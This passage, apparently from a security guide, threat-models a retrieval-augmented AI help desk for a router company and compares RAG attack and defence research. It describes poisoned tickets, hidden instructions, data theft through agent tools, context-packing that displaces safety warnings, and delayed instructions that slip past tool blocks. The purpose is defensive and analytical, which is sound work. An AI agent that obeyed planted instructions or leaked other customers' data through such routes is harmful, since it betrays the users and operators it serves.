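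The attacks come from MITRE ATLAS. One ATLAS technique is stealing data through an agent's tools, for example by sending emails or updating customer records. Another is destroying data through tools, which isn't possible here because the lookup account is read-only. Tool poisoning matters less while the company writes its own tools, but it would need a new row if the company connected someone else's.

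MITRE's grades for related techniques are sometimes inconsistent. MITRE grades the theft of data through an agent's tools as "realized" but the misuse of those tools in general as only "demonstrated". Stealing data this way is itself a misuse of the tools, so the general grade is probably out of date. An engineer should look up the most specific technique that fits rather than rely on the general one.

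### Ranking the entries

It is tempting to multiply each row's probability by its cost and sort the results. The trouble is that hardly anyone knows the probabilities. Suppose false repair advice costs the company $500 each time and happens between 5 and 20 times a year, while a leak of customer data would cost $200,000 and has a yearly chance of between 0.1% and 10%. The expected yearly costs are

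false advice: $2,500 to $10,000
data leak: $200 to $20,000

The ranges overlap, so the calculation can't rank the two. Using the midpoints would rank them, but only by hiding the uncertainty.

A more useful starting point is OWASP's advice, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, to assume that an attacker will eventually get the model to follow malicious instructions. For each row of the table, the engineer can then ask what the software would still prevent. Rows where a stranger can cause lasting harm and nothing would prevent it go to the top.

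The lookup tool's read-only account would stop the model from changing records but still let it read any customer's details. The lookup row ranks high until the company's software takes the customer number from the ticket instead of letting the model choose it. The memory row also ranks high, because no control protects it and one bad note can affect many later cases. The manual row can wait, since an attacker would need an employee's account and would have to get past an editor.

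False repair advice is less dramatic than data theft, but it shouldn't rank last. OWASP found misinformation among the leading threats by number of incidents, although it ranks seventh on the 2026 list. False advice can also occur without an attacker, as when an old ticket recommends a setting that a later software update made dangerous.

### Testing and updating

Each row needs a test, and the right kind depends on what enforces the control. If ordinary software takes the customer number from the ticket, a developer can request a different customer's record and confirm the software refuses. The same input should produce the same refusal every time, so a few well-chosen cases may be enough.

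The model's resistance to hidden instructions varies from one attempt to the next, so testing that row takes many attempts on a copy of the system with invented customers. If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. That limit applies only to attempts like the ones tested.

A new store, tool, permission or model version can make a row out of date, even if the tools keep their names, and a flaw in a similar product can too. The SalesBleed attack on Salesforce began with a public web form, so any company with such a form should have rechecked its ticket rows. MITRE revised its ATLAS entries on tool invocation and tool poisoning at the end of July 2026. The invocation entry now covers applications that an agent opens through a link without calling them as tools, which an inventory of tools alone would miss. It helps to write the date and the ATLAS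 version beside each grade.

The people who maintain the map need different columns. Nouyep and colleagues offer four views of their catalogue, one each for an architect, a head of security, a tester and a data protection officer. The data protection officer's view shows risks, the assets they affect and the available mitigations, but leaves out the technical route. Nobody has yet tested whether these views help people do their jobs.

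Companies can also add their own rules to the filter, but the order in which the rules run can affect the result. The published procedure replaces a risk's label whenever a later rule applies to it. This causes no problem yet because no risk appears in two of the current rules. If a company added a rule that mitigates a risk and ran it after one that eliminates the same risk, the impossible risk would reappear on the list.

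### Where the research is thin

A full table can still be misleading if the research behind it is uneven. Xu and colleagues counted attacks and defences at each point in the RAG pipeline, using the scheme they call SLOT:

| Point in the pipeline | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved text in the context | 1 | 21 |
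| Private knowledge | 16 | 19 |
| Total | 64 | 56 |

Many of the 33 defences at the next two points also counter planted documents, so the first row understates the defences against its 38 attacks. But it shows how little research there is on keeping such documents out. Of its four defences, two record or prove where evidence came from, and two trace a bad answer back to its source. The help desk's rule that only closed tickets enter the index may work well, but the engineer will find few studies of similar rules.

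There is a similar gap for attacks with aggregate targets (T2 in SLOT), which aren't aimed at questions or records chosen in advance. They are the main focus of 31 of the 64 attack papers, but of only 2 of the 56 defence papers and 1 of the 15 evaluation papers. At the help desk, such an attack might try to turn every answer about one router model against the product. Neither of the two defences would address that, because both mainly protect confidentiality. One creates an artificial copy of the documents with differential privacy, and the other tracks what a series of queries reveals.

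These counts cover only what researchers tested, and a defence may work against more than that. For example, RobustRAG counts as a defence for known targets, but its vote over isolated passages doesn't depend on knowing the question in advance. It might also help against an attack on a whole topic, but that would need testing.

The counts also depend on which papers the reviewers chose. A language model screened the search results for Xu and colleagues and found 552 eligible works, from which experts selected 132. They then added three from reference lists. A different selection could have changed the numbers, and the authors advise reading them as broad patterns. Other reviews give quite different overall ratios:

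| Review | Attack papers for each defence paper |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 64 / 56 ≈ 1.1 |
| Bodea and colleagues (privacy only) | 56% / 36% ≈ 1.6 |
| Nouyep and colleagues | 31 / 9 ≈ 3.4 |

The last ratio is probably inflated, because four of the six search phrases Nouyep and colleagues used named attacks, such as "RAG poisoning", and none contained the word "defence". The claim that RAG research as a whole neglects defence is therefore weak. The gap of 42 to 4 at the knowledge base is much harder to explain by selection alone.

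### Why success rates can't be ranked together

The evidence column contains grades instead of percentages because percentages from different studies often measure different things. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with several well-known results, including these three:

| Study | Result | What the number measures | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 97% | Known questions that received the attacker's answer | Five planted passages for each question |
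| Topic-FlipRAG | 0.49 | Change in the stance of answers across a topic | The attacker needn't know the exact questions |
| RobustRAG | 69–71% | Questions with a guaranteed correct answer | A limited number of corrupted passages |

A high number is good for the attacker in the first two rows but good for the defender in the third. It also doesn't make sense to call PoisonedRAG twice as effective as Topic-FlipRAG, because PoisonedRAG changes one answer while Topic-FlipRAG shifts opinion across a topic.

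Results from two studies may not be comparable even when both use the same measure. Suppose defence A cuts one attack's success rate from 90% to 30%, and defence B cuts another's from 60% to 20%. Each stops two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. But if A was tested against a fixed attack with five planted documents, and B against an attacker who knew the defence but could plant only one, we can't tell from these figures which defence is better. This problem is common because few defences have been tested against attackers who adapt to them.

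Privacy studies are even harder to compare, because they use different measures and no formula converts one into another. Some report how well an attacker can tell included documents from excluded ones, some count exact copies, and others count pieces of personal information.

To make such differences visible, Xu and colleagues propose a short reporting card to accompany every result. Here is how the router company might fill one in after testing its rule for tickets, with invented figures:

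| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| SLOT labels | S1, L1, O1, T1: a planted document, a check before indexing, integrity, a known question |
| Attacker's knowledge and access | Knows the question; can submit tickets; can't see the index |
| Attacker's budget | Three tickets for each question |
| System under test | 40,000 tickets, five passages retrieved, named model versions |
| Assumptions | Staff read each ticket before they close it |
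| Adaptive attacker? | Yes, the attacker knows the rule |
| Result under attack | 6 wrong answers to 100 questions |
| Usefulness without an attack | 86% of answers correct, down from 88% without the rule |
| Delay | None for the user; tickets enter the index a day later |
| Uncertainty | True rate of wrong answers probably between 2% and 13% |

A buyer comparing two such cards could see whether the attackers had the same access and budget, and whether a system achieved a low attack success rate by giving fewer useful answers. For privacy tests, the card also records what fraction of the store the attacker recovered and how many queries that took.

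The card can't make unlike results comparable. Comparing them would require researchers to run different defences against the same attacks on the same system, and no such shared test yet covers the whole pipeline. Xu and colleagues have published a specification for one but no software to run it. Because SLOT leaves out tool calls, the help desk would need to add each tool's permissions to its cards.

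### Failures that cross components

The help desk's controls can all pass their own tests while the system still leaks customer data. Suppose the company has fixed the lookup tool so that it returns only the ticket sender's record, and software fills in the sender's email address on the reply. Search returns the most relevant closed tickets, as intended. One of them contains another customer's name and home address, the model includes these in its reply, and the email tool sends the reply to the correct recipient.

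This can happen without an attack. But if the ticket's sender is an attacker, the fixed recipient gives no protection, because the attacker is the recipient. The company has to keep other customers' details out of the context, for example by removing them from tickets before they enter the index, and it has to do the same for notes in the shared memory. The email row should therefore rank higher than one would expect from its control.

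Documents that are harmless individually can also cause trouble together. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe attacks on the step that packs retrieved passages into a limited context. Each document may look relevant and harmless, but do damage by pushing out other passages. Suppose the help desk allows 3,000 tokens for retrieved text and adds passages in order of rank. Two past tickets of 1,400 tokens each leave only 200, so a 500-token manual page with a safety warning doesn't fit. Both tickets could be accurate, and checking each document separately would find nothing wrong. Limiting tickets to half of the space would leave room for the manual page.

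An attacker can also get past a control by delaying the attack. Some assistants block certain tools while untrusted text is in the context. MITRE lists a demonstrated technique in which the malicious instructions take effect only in a later interaction, when the block may no longer apply. A test that ends after one reply would miss this attack.

Nor can an engineer simply multiply the results of separate tests. If two filters each miss 10% of malicious tickets and their mistakes are independent, together they miss

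0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

If the same tickets fool both filters, the pair still misses 10%. Filters that look for similar signs are likely to make similar mistakes, so the second may add little. Defences can even interfere with each other. Nouyep and colleagues cite work on classifiers in which combining defences sometimes weakened security, though that work did not cover RAG.

Xu and colleagues recommend putting a control on every surface and testing each control separately against an attacker who knows how it works. The company needs these tests to find out which control failed, but it also needs to test the whole system over several sessions, with the same permissions as the live one.

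For the help desk, a tester could submit a ticket containing a unique serial number under an invented customer's name, close it normally and search for the number over the following weeks. The number should appear in the ticket store and perhaps in the logs. If it appears in a reply to a different customer, the retriever or the memory supplied it, and the logged contexts should show which.
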